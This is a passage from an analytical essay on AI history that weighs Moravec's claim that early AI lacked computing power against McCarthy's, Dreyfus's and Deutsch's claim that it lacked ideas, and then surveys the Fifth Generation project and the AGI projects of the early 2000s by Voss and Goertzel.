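Moravec's other evidence is chess. Computer makers liked the publicity and lent chess programmers their fastest machines, so chess programs were never stuck at 1 MIPS. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1976, revised 1978) reports that a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open in March 1977 on a machine about twenty times as fast as earlier chess computers. Chess programs kept improving steadily until Deep Blue beat Kasparov, while the rest of AI seemed to stand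 still. But Moravec gives some of the credit to "a handful of good ideas". The complete rules of chess also fit on a page, so progress in chess is weak evidence about problems where a program also has to know a great deal about the world.

### The median machine or the largest

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace of AI progress in Moravec's 1998 essay. If it was the typical researcher's, Hanson argued, funders could speed up AI enormously by dismissing almost all researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the largest computer that any AI researcher had, Moravec still needed to show that this computer's power had also stayed near 1 MIPS. Hanson also doubted that computing power was the main limit in the fields most researchers had chosen, where they thought programs lacked knowledge.

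Moravec answered mainly that AI lacked money. Everything spent on it over the decades, he wrote, would not have bought one serious supercomputer, let alone paid for its upkeep. Nearly all supercomputers went to nuclear weapons laboratories and National Security Agency codebreakers, and even the weather service had to use cheaper machines. A minor reason, he added, was that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need more computing power.

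The claim about money is wrong. DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s cost about $15 million over five years, and Moravec lists the CDC 7600 at $10 million. The $274 million that the federal government spent on AI in 1988 would have bought 27 Cray-2s. If manufacturers had had machines to spare, AI's leaders and funders could have bought a few supercomputers by employing fewer people, but they preferred to spend the money on people. The reason Moravec calls minor may therefore have mattered a good deal, since people who believed the resource view would probably have spent the money differently.

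Moravec had a better reply when Hanson raised the Connection Machine as a counterexample. Several AI centres received one, but Moravec said they hardly used it because others found it as disappointing as he had with his mapping program. The later CM-5 had a more flexible network, but even the smallest cost a few million dollars. So the largest computer in an AI laboratory was less powerful in practice than its specifications suggested. This reply doesn't cover the 1960s and 1970s, for which Moravec gave Hanson no figures beyond those for the machines in his essay.

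Hanson's other option was to pool the money. Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to 1 per cent of the sites would make each a hundred times more powerful and gain about seven years, but that the political backlash would probably cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's own logic, concentrating the remaining tenth at a few sites would still be better than the existing arrangement, and asked whether Moravec endorsed that.

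Moravec built a small model to show how giving fewer researchers more computing power could bring human-level AI sooner. It assumes that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the workstation provides 100 MIPS in year 1, that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. If 1,000 researchers each have an ordinary workstation, their machines become fast enough in year 20. Giving each researcher *k* times as much computing power brings that date forward by log₂ *k* years. Dismissing half the researchers and doubling the power of the others moves it to year 19. With 125 researchers who each have eight times the power, it is year 17, and with ten researchers who each run a computer that costs $10 million a year, it is year 14.

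(Moravec is being hard on the ten. Their salaries and computers come to $101 million a year, about half the original budget. If they spent all of it on computers, they would gain another year.)

The model shows only when the hardware would be ready. A thousand people working for twenty years do 20,000 person-years of work, while ten people working for fourteen years do 140. To finish six years sooner, the small team would have to make the same discoveries with less than one-hundredth of the labour. Moravec did not believe it could, because he thought AI would come from an enormous amount of trial and error, with much depending on luck, and so would require many attempts.

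Hanson called this the start of a model, which still needed to specify how many successful trials a given number of researchers would achieve with a given number of MIPS. He added that if researchers did not become less productive as their number grew, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap enough.

Moravec conceded that with enough computing power "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", and he would keep the thousand researchers because somebody has to find out what works. This is close to the ideas view. The remaining disagreement is over which input was scarcer at the time. Moravec thought it was obviously computing power, because he had seen mobile robots go from failing to cross a room in the 1980s to driving across the country in the 1990s.

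### What a failure on a weak machine proves

Critics of early AI took its failures as evidence against its methods. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the methods ever had enough computing power to succeed, and a short calculation makes this precise.

Suppose someone in the 1970s gives an approach one chance in five of being sound, meaning that it would lead to general intelligence if it had enough computing power and data. Researchers try it and fail. An unsound approach was bound to fail. A sound one fails with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance that a sound approach would have succeeded on the machines of the time. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives

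P(sound, given failure) = 0.2(1 − *s*) / [0.2(1 − *s*) + 0.8].

If the machines were very probably good enough, with *s* at 0.9, the probability drops from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent, and people would be right to give up. If *s* is 0.5, it drops to 11 per cent. If the machines were almost certainly too weak, with *s* at 0.01, it drops only to 19.8 per cent. Someone who accepts Moravec's gap of a million should therefore have learned almost nothing about symbolic AI or neural networks from their failures in the 1970s.

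But the failures do not show that the machines were too weak. Suppose ten approaches all fail, and three explanations seemed equally likely beforehand. The first is that the machines were too weak for any approach to work. The second is that the machines were adequate but none of the ten approaches was sound. The third is bad luck, where the machines were adequate and each approach had a 20 per cent chance of being sound and, if sound, a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. Ten failures were certain under either of the first two explanations. Under the third, each approach had an 18 per cent chance of succeeding, so the chance that all ten would fail was 0.82¹⁰, or about 14 per cent. The failures are therefore evidence against bad luck, but they do not favour weak machines over bad ideas.

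Ten attempts at AI would all be certain to fail if the machines were too weak or if the ideas were bad. If these two explanations and bad luck each start with a probability of 33 per cent, ten failures lower the probability of bad luck to 6 per cent and raise the other two to 47 per cent each. These numbers are invented, but any others would show the same pattern. A long run of failures is therefore good evidence that something basic was missing, but it doesn't help to determine whether that was computing power or the right ideas.

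### An excuse for every approach

When *s*, the chance that a sound approach would have succeeded on the machines of its time, is close to zero, failure barely changes the probability that an approach is sound. This holds for every approach, including crackpot schemes. An approach that began with a chance of one in five is still about four times as likely to be sound as one that began at one in twenty. Moravec's argument therefore gives researchers a reason to try old approaches again on faster machines, but no reason to start with one rather than another.

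Włodzisław Duch, a specialist in computational intelligence who also commented on Moravec's essay, cited Japan's fifth-generation project of the 1980s. Its organisers had advertised how many logical inferences a second their machines would make, but the project achieved little. Duch said that speed and the right structure were both necessary. Moravec replied that scale still mattered more than most people in AI believed. Nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, he wrote, and a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than ours, while AI's computers had fallen short by a factor of a hundred million. By that reasoning, the Japanese machines were also too weak for their failure to reveal much about the approach. The argument is consistent, but it could excuse the failure of any approach until machines match the brain's computing power.

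Moravec did not pick the approach that later succeeded. In his 1998 replies, he wrote that control and learning systems more specialised than neural networks seemed "much superior for robots". Moravec, now 77, says AI is roughly on the course he predicted, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a new interview. But he admits he expected advanced AI to consist of modular programs with human-coded abilities, and did not foresee neural networks developing those abilities from data.

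Moravec did anticipate the division between training and inference that the AI industry now relies on. In the 1998 essay he proposed that supercomputers at the factory would learn from large sets of examples, and that makers would copy the results into many robots with modest processors. Gwern (2026) refers to Moravec's "vindication" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, though one question on the list, drafted by an AI model, asks him which part of his forecast was right by accident. The interview suggests that Moravec was right to see computing power as the obstacle but chose the wrong program.

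The resource view has many more supporters now than it had in 1976. *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025), a comic essay by a computer-vision researcher who now tests AI models, calls it the "Compute Theory of Everything". Samuel Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing vision systems around carefully chosen assumptions. In early 2021 he was shocked when a simple system beat them because it used far more computing power in training. He then found that Moravec had made the argument 45 years earlier, and Rich Sutton a similar one in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Albanie starts from Moravec's claim that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster hardware, and concludes that no plateau is in sight because far more hardware is on order.

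New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a blog post about the essay, objects that computing power is necessary but not sufficient. The post also calls language models a limited design, but the objection doesn't depend on that claim. By the time Albanie's systems lost, researchers had spent years learning that neural networks improve with more computing power. His defeat is good evidence that, within an approach that works, adding power improves results more than designing more carefully does. In 1976 nobody knew which approach would work, and nobody could have worked it out from Moravec's argument.

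## The case that AI lacked ideas

The view that AI lacked ideas more than hardware is as old as the field. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

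Only a handful of digital computers existed at the time of the proposal, and none had more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory, according to *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Thirty kilobytes hold about fifteen pages of typed text. Hardly anyone had yet tried to write an intelligent program, so the proposers' opinion is weak evidence that such machines were adequate. But it does show that AI researchers expected a shortage of ideas from the start, and did not invent that explanation after their failures. The proposers hoped that ten people working for a summer could make a significant advance on the problem.

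### McCarthy's answer to Moravec

McCarthy still held this view twenty-one years later. Moravec dated his essay on raw power 12 May 1976, and by 29 May McCarthy had written his objections, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even on machines a billion times more powerful, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough.

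The two claims are compatible because the computation a problem needs depends on the method. A machine a billion times faster would still need 28 hours to solve the twenty-move search problem, while the original machine would need only 58 minutes using the rule that discards seven choices in ten.

McCarthy's most damaging objection was to Moravec's statement that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. He called it "simply false". Moravec's argument depends heavily on this statement, because if the methods existed and only ran too slowly, then the field's problem was speed. Such a method did exist for chess, because the rules define every legal move and who has won, so a program can in principle try everything. But nobody could say what a program should try one by one to understand a story, or how it would recognise a correct understanding. The Dartmouth proposal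 had already noted that trying all possible answers works only if a machine can test whether an answer is valid.

McCarthy also conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase Moravec wanted. An inefficient program may be much easier to invent than an efficient one, in which case faster machines would bring AI sooner even if they weren't necessary. By 2002, computing speed per dollar had risen about a millionfold since the early 1970s. McCarthy could have objected only that the money spent on hardware had not produced the ideas AI needed, not that it was wasted.

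He was less persuasive about neural networks. He thought Moravec was arguing that machines should use them because animals do, and replied that evolution can reach only some of the designs available to an engineer. He added that he might have misunderstood Moravec, who was in fact explaining why animals came to rely on nerves in addition to hormones.

### A test on one picture

McCarthy proposed an experiment on vision. Moravec had estimated that the human visual system applies about a thousand simple operations to each picture. A PDP-10 would take 160 seconds to apply one of them to a million-point picture, so all thousand would take 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours. McCarthy remarked that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and he expected the new KL-10 to finish the job in 32,000 seconds, a little under nine hours. Moravec could therefore demonstrate a brute-force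 solution to vision if one existed.

The test judges a program's method separately from its speed. Moravec arrived at his gap of a million by comparing rates, and the eye handles ten pictures a second. A program that interprets a single photograph can run overnight, whereas a robot has to keep up with the world. Moravec had also cut his estimate by a factor of 16 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. McCarthy thought the saving should be larger, but even a factor of 16 would bring the KL-10's time down to 33 minutes.

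Moravec had two possible defences. First, a PDP-10 program could address only 262,144 words of memory, and a million-point picture packed four points to a word would fill 250,000 of them, leaving almost no room for the program or its results. Second, nobody writes such a program correctly the first time, and a researcher who needed a thousand trial runs would occupy a PDP-10 day and night for five years, or a KL-10 for one. McCarthy's test is therefore fair to someone who already has the method, as Moravec said the field did, but too strict for someone who hopes to find it by experiment.

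Later evidence partly supports each of them. Moravec reported in 1998 that programs running at 10 MIPS could find solid objects in clutter in about an hour. A PDP-10 would have needed about 15 hours, so for this one task, a 1976 machine with enough memory would have sufficed if somebody had written the program. But people wrote it when they had machines that could run it in an hour, as Moravec would have predicted.

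### What McCarthy thought was missing

McCarthy did not change his mind as computers got faster. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) said that human-level AI would not come from another thousandfold increase in speed, more facts of the same kind in a large database of common sense, or bigger neural networks. He thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas, and since nobody can schedule those, human-level AI might take five years or five hundred. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them".

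McCarthy was fairly definite about what the missing ideas should address. One of his examples was an old physics puzzle about finding the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer uses the difference in air pressure between the top and the bottom. But one could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a string and measure the string, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the figure. McCarthy used the puzzle to argue that there is no limit to the everyday facts that might be useful. Running faster would not lead a program that knows only about pressure to any of the other solutions.

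Everyday reasoning also requires drawing conclusions that later facts may overturn. Someone who hears about a bird assumes that it can fly, and drops the assumption on learning that it is a penguin. Ordinary mathematical logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. McCarthy and others had worked since the 1970s on nonmonotonic reasoning, which extends logic to allow it. McCarthy also wanted programs that could take in a new fact without a programmer redesigning them.

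McCarthy noted that MYCIN, the blood-infection program, did better than medical students and practising doctors as long as its users respected its limits. It could represent bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, doctors, hospitals, death or events happening in time. The experts whose knowledge went into it knew about all of these, but the programmers had no good way to include them, and a faster computer would only have produced the same advice sooner.

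His other main example was chess. Programs had reached grandmaster level, but he thought they did it by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". He compared the competition to build chess champions with geneticists breeding fruit flies for races. Programs still played the board game Go very badly in 2007. People divide a Go position into parts, analyse each part and then work out how the parts affect one another, and nobody knew how to program this. He expected research to overcome the weakness sooner or later.

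From such cases he drew a general rule. If people beat computers at a task, or if computers need a great deal of computation to match people, then the programmers do not understand the mechanisms that the task requires. But this rule counts both failure and success that takes heavy computation as evidence that AI lacked ideas. It also assumes that people manage with little computation, which Moravec denied. If the brain does the work of 100 million MIPS, a program that needs as much may be no less efficient than a person.

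Later results count against his dismissal of bigger neural networks. The most capable AI systems are now built on networks vastly larger than those of 2004, though researchers also changed the networks' design. Go programs overtook the best human players in 2016 by combining learned networks with search, and their designers did not have to specify how people divide up a position.

### Limits of knowledge and limits of computing

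People who think AI lacked ideas disagree about what was missing. McCarthy wanted new ways to represent knowledge and reason with it. Others thought the existing methods were adequate but programs contained too little knowledge.

McCarthy distinguished two kinds of problem in the abstract for a lecture at the University of Toronto. In the first, a program lacks the facts that determine an answer. In the second, it has the facts but must still find a path "through the combinatorial maze of possibilities". Unlimited time would solve only the second kind. A chess program would then play perfectly, so its limit is computing, but a program with no facts about janitors would still miss the janitor, so its limit is knowledge.

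Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, made the most determined attempt to give AI programs the knowledge they lacked. In 1984 he began Cyc (from "encyclopedia") at MCC, a research consortium in Texas that American companies had formed partly in response to Japan's computer plans. Lenat thought expert systems were brittle because they had no common sense to fall back on. He liked to point out that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might tell the owner of a rusty car that the car had measles.

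For Cyc, Lenat's team set out to write down what encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows it, for example that a person cannot be in two places at once and that dead people stay dead. They wrote these facts and rules in a language based on formal logic, and a separate program drew conclusions from them. Because some statements hold only in certain settings, they divided the collection into contexts, so that Cyc could treat vampires as real in a novel but not in a hospital. Lenat intended Cyc to learn mainly by reading once it contained enough knowledge to make sense of ordinary text, with people answering its questions. McCarthy described the result in 2007 as a "large but spotty" collection.

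Hanson drew the same distinction when he questioned Moravec's argument. Moravec's evidence came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, and Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they could see that processors limited progress there. They worked in other fields, where they attributed slow progress to the huge amount of knowledge still to be encoded. If so, Moravec had drawn his evidence from the fields most likely to support his argument.

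Moravec answered that Newell, Simon, McCarthy and their followers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of human thought. Most of what people know how to do is unconscious, he wrote, and requires trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. In *Ripples and Puddles* he allowed that the view that AI lacked ideas can seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. His figures support this. Detecting an edge at one point of a picture takes about 100 instructions, so a 1-MIPS computer needs 100 seconds for a million points, while the retina processes ten such pictures a second. McCarthy had also been more cautious about vision than about intelligence in 1976, when he qualified his claim about vision with "perhaps".

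The equipment of the time also helps explain why AI concentrated on conscious reasoning. Brooks recalls that in the early 1960s a researcher in computer vision had to photograph a scene on film, make a print, wrap it round a rotating drum and scan it with a single light sensor. Work on chess or logic needed only a keyboard and a printer. Researchers may have missed some ideas that would have come only from working with cameras.

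Moravec had called for terabytes of knowledge, and Hanson asked whether progress in collecting it would also keep pace with hardware. Moravec did not answer directly, but he accepted that perfecting bigger systems would take far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

A terabyte holds ten billion facts if each takes up 100 bytes. A person who enters 100 facts every working day enters about 25,000 a year, so entering them all by hand would take 400,000 person-years. Lenat could reply that a program able to draw conclusions needs far fewer facts because it can work out the rest. Otherwise, the knowledge has to come from existing material, such as the 14 to 28 terabytes of public web pages in 2002.

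Missing knowledge therefore supports either the ideas view or the resource view, depending on how a program can acquire it. If programs can learn what they need from raw text and pictures, early AI lacked data, which is a resource, but if people must first work out how to represent the knowledge, it lacked ideas. McCarthy believed that people must do this first. He wrote that programs can learn only what their formalisms can represent, and that nearly all existing learning systems could represent very little.

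### Mistaken ideas about the mind

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, thought AI researchers were wrong about what thinking is. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired him to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon led there. He concluded that they had shown computers could solve certain kinds of problem but had gained no insight into intelligence itself (Brey 2001).

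In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described three things people do that programs do not. First, people have a vague awareness of the background, which he called fringe consciousness. It lets a good chess player feel drawn to one part of the board without examining moves one at a time. Second, people see what is essential in a problem, while a program resorts to trial and error. Third, people tolerate ambiguity, understanding a sentence well enough for the occasion without listing every possible meaning.

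Dreyfus supported this with a record of early successes that came to nothing. The chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960, two years after they suggested that only "moderate extrapolation" separated existing programs from much greater feats. Five American agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in the decade after the first mechanical dictionary. Dreyfus quoted the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who explained that researchers had quickly solved many problems without realising that these were the easy ones. His explanation is still a good warning against extrapolating from a field's first results.

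Dreyfus thought that the remaining kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing example. So he too blamed the machines, but for being digital rather than slow. McCarthy replied that a computer can simulate any other kind of machine, and events have favoured him on this. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching 200 million positions a second, and neural networks on ordinary digital hardware now translate languages and recognise pictures. But Dreyfus was right that small improvements to the programs of 1965 would not lead to these abilities.

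Dreyfus did sometimes base his arguments on speed. He argued that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could not move fast enough to play ping-pong, and Papert (1968) made fun of this argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Robots have since learned to play the game.

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computation, made a different philosophical case in his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", of which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published a shortened version. Unlike Dreyfus, he was certain that an ordinary computer could be intelligent. The laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, including a brain, as closely as one likes. Yet he thought the field had made no progress in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would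 have been.

Deutsch blamed a false theory of knowledge. He thought researchers were trying to build machines that turn experiences and rewards into ideas. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people guess at explanations and then criticise their guesses, rather than extracting knowledge from experience. He considered a program that cannot create new explanations this way to be different in kind from an AGI, not a primitive version of one. At a later event at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he maintained that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. By that reasoning, a program that produced good new explanations would be evidence against his view, but better chess or translation would not.

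Deutsch also wrote that AI might be missing only a single idea. People can create explanations and apes cannot, so he reasoned that the information responsible must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. But a small genetic difference could also make the same kind of brain grow larger. By Moravec's 1976 figures, a chimpanzee's brain is a third the size of a person's. Deutsch's argument suggests that the last evolutionary step was simple, but it doesn't show that the step was a new idea rather than an increase in scale.

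Ben Goertzel, one of the founders of AGI research, answered Deutsch the same year with more ordinary explanations: computer hardware was still much weaker than the brain, funders had spent very little on AGI compared with narrow AI, and it was hard to combine many complicated components into a system whose behaviour depended on all of them. The first explanation is compatible with Deutsch's own premise, because a guarantee that holds "given enough time and memory" does not show that the machines of 2012 had enough of either. The third is closer to the view that AI lacked ideas, since nobody had worked out how the parts should fit together.

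### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In the 1980s, Japan tried to reach machine intelligence by building much faster computers for logic, which served as a rough test of the dispute. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and the country's main electronics firms began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and gave it ten years. They planned to combine a programming language suited to logical deduction with machines that carried out many steps at once. According to the jacket of a book promoting the project, the computers would be able to reason, make judgements and understand speech and writing.

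The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS). An inference is one step of deduction, such as concluding from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" that Socrates is mortal. Computers of the early 1980s ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS, and the target was 100 million to a billion. The project's first workstation reached about 30,000. By 1992 its largest parallel machines, with up to 512 processors, had reached roughly the lower end of the target, at least a thousand times the speed available at the start.

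The machines did not understand speech or hold conversations. The project had gradually narrowed its work to parallel computers and the software to run them. It produced respectable research in that area, including a theorem prover that settled some open questions in algebra. Japanese manufacturers showed little interest in selling the machines, because ordinary workstations were improving quickly and ran the software customers already had. MITI offered the project's programs free to anyone. Its next large computing programme featured neural networks prominently.

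Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT and a critic of AI, had predicted much of this. In his 1983 review of the book in The New York Review of Books, he expected some remarkable hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs. He thought the prospects of full success were very dim if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" had their usual meanings.

When Duch cited the project against Moravec in 1998, he also listed problems that he doubted faster machines alone would solve, including how to represent complicated knowledge, how to represent time and space, and whether intelligence needs a body. He wrote that finding the right structure was fairly easy for chess, harder for Go and harder still for everyday thinking. He did not think copying the brain would avoid this problem, because researchers could simulate a few neurons accurately or many neurons crudely, and the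 crude ones did not do the same job.

Moravec's reply, that the machines were still far too small, is hard to refute for human-level intelligence. People estimated at the time that an inference takes at least 100 ordinary instructions, so 100 million LIPS is at least 10,000 MIPS. That could still be ten thousand times short of his figure for the brain. But a lack of computing power cannot explain why the project fell short of its more modest aims, because other people achieved one of them on much weaker machines.

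In 1992, the year the Japanese project's ten years ended, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated its speech recogniser Sphinx II. It handled continuous speech from any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuits for processing sound, while the Japanese machines had nearly ninety times as much computing power. The program had learned statistical patterns from volunteers' recordings instead of using rules of logic written by its designers. The comparison is limited, because the Japanese had mostly stopped working on speech by then and recognising words is a much smaller achievement than understanding them. Still, for this task, a better method and more data mattered more than having nearly ninety times the computing power.

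## The case that by the early 2000s it was time to try again

Both sides of this dispute had reasons to put off building a general system. Moravec did not expect affordable hardware until 2020 or 2030, and McCarthy thought the missing ideas might take five or five hundred years. Around 2002 a few researchers, most of them outside the main laboratories, decided to start at once. They believed that the machines were now good enough and only the right design was missing.

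### A general learner on a desktop computer

In August 2002, Peter Voss wrote in *Essentials of general intelligence* that existing hardware and software were "adequate for engineering practical AGI systems", given the right design (Voss, 2002). According to Singularity Weblog, he had sold his share of a successful company in 1993 and studied intelligence for years before starting Adaptive A.I. in 2001.

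He used "adequate" to mean only that an ordinary computer could run a working prototype, which more money could then scale up. His design aimed first at roughly the abilities of an animal and left language, logic and abstract thought for later. He expected human-level ability to require very substantial resources.

The prototype ran on a single PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory. It could process several complex patterns a second while storing well over a million features. Voss planned to test it in small simulated worlds. In one test, it would guard a factory, learning to recognize normal conditions by watching and minor disturbances from examples. It would raise the alarm at anything else, and look more closely whenever something seemed odd. Voss admitted that programs had done such things many times before, but he thought it was new for one system to learn all its tasks without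 task-specific programming.

By Moravec's figures, if this PC ran at the 2,100 MIPS that $1,000 bought in 2002, it had about a fiftieth of the power of a mouse's brain and roughly a 50,000th of a person's. Voss also accepted that generality reduces efficiency. He wrote that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language and direct air traffic.

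Voss accepted the gap because he did not intend to copy the brain. Moravec had used the history of flight to argue for stronger engines, but Voss pointed out that building a plane is much easier than reverse-engineering a bird. An engineered mind needs none of the machinery that lets a brain grow and repair itself, and it can use whatever algorithms suit the computer. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some saving in computing power, but it does not show whether the saving would approach the factor of fifty that Voss needed just to match the mouse.

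Voss did blame hardware for one earlier failure. In 1994 Valeriy Nenov and Michael Dyer of UCLA described a system similar to his that ran on a Connection Machine. He thought the limited hardware of the time had probably hampered it severely.

### What Voss thought others had got wrong

Voss listed twelve design choices on which he disagreed with most AI researchers, several of them about knowledge. He thought the mark of intelligence was the ability to acquire knowledge, so people who typed facts into databases were doing work that a real AGI would do for itself. He also doubted that such facts meant anything to a program like Cyc, which could store statements about cats and dogs without ever having perceived an animal. He added that researchers who selected and tidied a program's data beforehand were supplying much of the intelligence themselves.

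Voss also wanted a system that learned continuously from its surroundings and chose for itself what to attend to. He thought back-propagation, the method most neural-network researchers used, was poorly suited to learning bit by bit. It works backwards from a network's errors to adjust its connection strengths, usually on a fixed collection of examples. He also rejected attempts to evolve intelligence, because nobody had a single measure of general intelligence for evolution to maximise. He called robotics, language and formal logic "a costly sideshow" at that stage because he believed higher thought needed only modest additions to what animals can do.

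His preference for learned knowledge over typed-in knowledge has held up well, but his advice on learning methods and language has not. Today's language models learn mainly by back-propagation from text that people collected in advance, and they came closer to general ability through language than anyone did by trying to reproduce animal intelligence first.

Voss gave past failures little weight because he thought the field had largely abandoned AGI without trying it properly. In his caricature, 80 per cent of AI researchers don't believe in general intelligence, 80 per cent of the rest don't think machines can reach human level any time soon, 80 per cent of those remaining work on specialised projects anyway, and 80 per cent of the last group have a poor conceptual framework. That leaves fewer than two researchers in a thousand. If he was even roughly right, thirty years without AGI is weak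 evidence against both the machines and the ideas, because hardly anyone was trying to build it.

### Why the earlier general systems stalled

Voss wrote his paper as a chapter for the book that gave AGI research its name. The book's editors, Pennachin and Goertzel, complained that work on general intelligence had acquired a reputation like that of perpetual-motion machines, although AGI, unlike perpetual motion, violates no known law of physics. They also thought that solving specialised problems one at a time contributed less to solving the general one than most AI researchers assumed, because the best way to build one part of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole.

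They faulted each of the famous general projects for a different reason. They thought any mind that plans probably has to break goals into smaller ones, as GPS did, but that GPS did this too rigidly. Cyc needed so much encoding by hand that it drifted away from AGI, and its explicit facts covered only a small part of what a mind must know. Japan's Fifth Generation project treated intelligence as pure engineering, with no underlying theory of mind. They thought the AI community had wrongly concluded from the project that all-in-one systems were a bad idea, when the problem was building one without a sound theory.

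They did not blame slow machines for any of these failures. Their account of the past is therefore close to the view that AI lacked ideas, except that they believed they now had some. But the diagnosis of the Japanese project is too easy to make, because anyone can say that a failed project had no theory of mind or a mistaken one, just as Moravec could always say that the machine was too small.

Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel's own project, Novamente, was a fairer test of whether a theory would help. Goertzel had worked out its theory in a series of books from 1993 onwards and had already tried to build a mind at Webmind, a company with more than 120 employees that lasted from 1997 to 2001. Novamente combined about two dozen processes, roughly a quarter of them based on logic, in one system with a shared way of representing knowledge. When Pennachin and Goertzel described it, they had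 built about 25 per cent of the design. They acknowledged that the approaches in their book contradicted one another, so many of the contributors had to be wrong about something important.

### The objection that it was too early

By 2006 enough people had AGI projects to hold a workshop, which about 40 researchers attended. Pei Wang and Goertzel opened the volume of its papers, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), with replies to eight common objections, including "It is too early to work on AGI." The book's case on timing rests on the state of the ideas. Goertzel conceded in the preface that nobody had built a program with even roughly human-level general intelligence, but he thought researchers now had "a sufficiently rich intellectual toolkit" to think about one in detail and make serious attempts at designing it. As evidence, he pointed to designs that had been abstract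 in the earlier book, whose papers mostly dated from 2002 and 2003, and that now came with mathematical and experimental results.

That is a good reason to start work, since people seldom find out what is wrong with a design until they try to build it, but a weaker reason to expect success soon. The workshop ended with a panel on what was holding AGI back. *How soon to Artificial General Intelligence?*, a blog post about the panel, lists nine obstacles, including too little money, too few researchers, clumsy programming languages, and ignorance of how to build an intelligent machine or even what the goal was. Slow computers are not among the nine, so the panellists evidently agreed with Voss about hardware. But without knowing what they were trying to build, they couldn't be sure what it would run on. Some expected AGI within a decade and others only towards the end of the century.

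### The Internet as a home for machine minds

Goertzel thought networks as well as processors had changed the prospects for AGI. He developed the idea in his 2001 book *Creating Internet Intelligence*, whose subtitle includes the phrases "distributed digital consciousness" and "emerging global brain". In the October 2007 interview *Ben Goertzel*, Nason (2007) asked him whether networks might give rise to a distributed consciousness. Goertzel described what he called a mindplex, a mind whose parts are conscious minds with their own goals. Several AI programs might form one by working closely together and sharing their knowledge, or people and programs might form one together. He thought a global brain made of people would still be fairly primitive, because it would depend on them.

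He also had a more practical use for the Internet in mind. Novamente would control a character in an online virtual world such as Second Life, where it could see, move, talk and deal with others in a simple setting, and where millions of visitors might help teach it. He compared this to Google, which had become good at search by using the judgement people had already put into the links on their web pages. The comparison was a good one, though Google's search did not depend on people deliberately teaching it. Language models later learned in the same indirect way from what people had written on the web.

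### What Goertzel said about hardware

Goertzel's remarks about computing power are hard to reconcile. In the introduction to the first AGI book, he and Pennachin called existing AGI prototypes "extremely resource intensive". They thought ordinary desktop machines might run AGI software comfortably in ten or twenty years, but that in the meantime "one can never have enough CPU cycles". In October 2007, however, he told Nason that most past AGI projects had failed for "purely conceptual reasons", not because of weak hardware or scarce money, and that hardware would not be the limiting factor for Novamente. In his 2012 reply to Deutsch, he included weak hardware and scarce funding among the reasons AGI did not yet exist.

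The two statements are about different things, which resolves part of the conflict. In 2007 he was explaining why other people's projects had failed, and in 2012 why nobody had succeeded yet. A project with a bad theory may fail long before it runs short of computing power.

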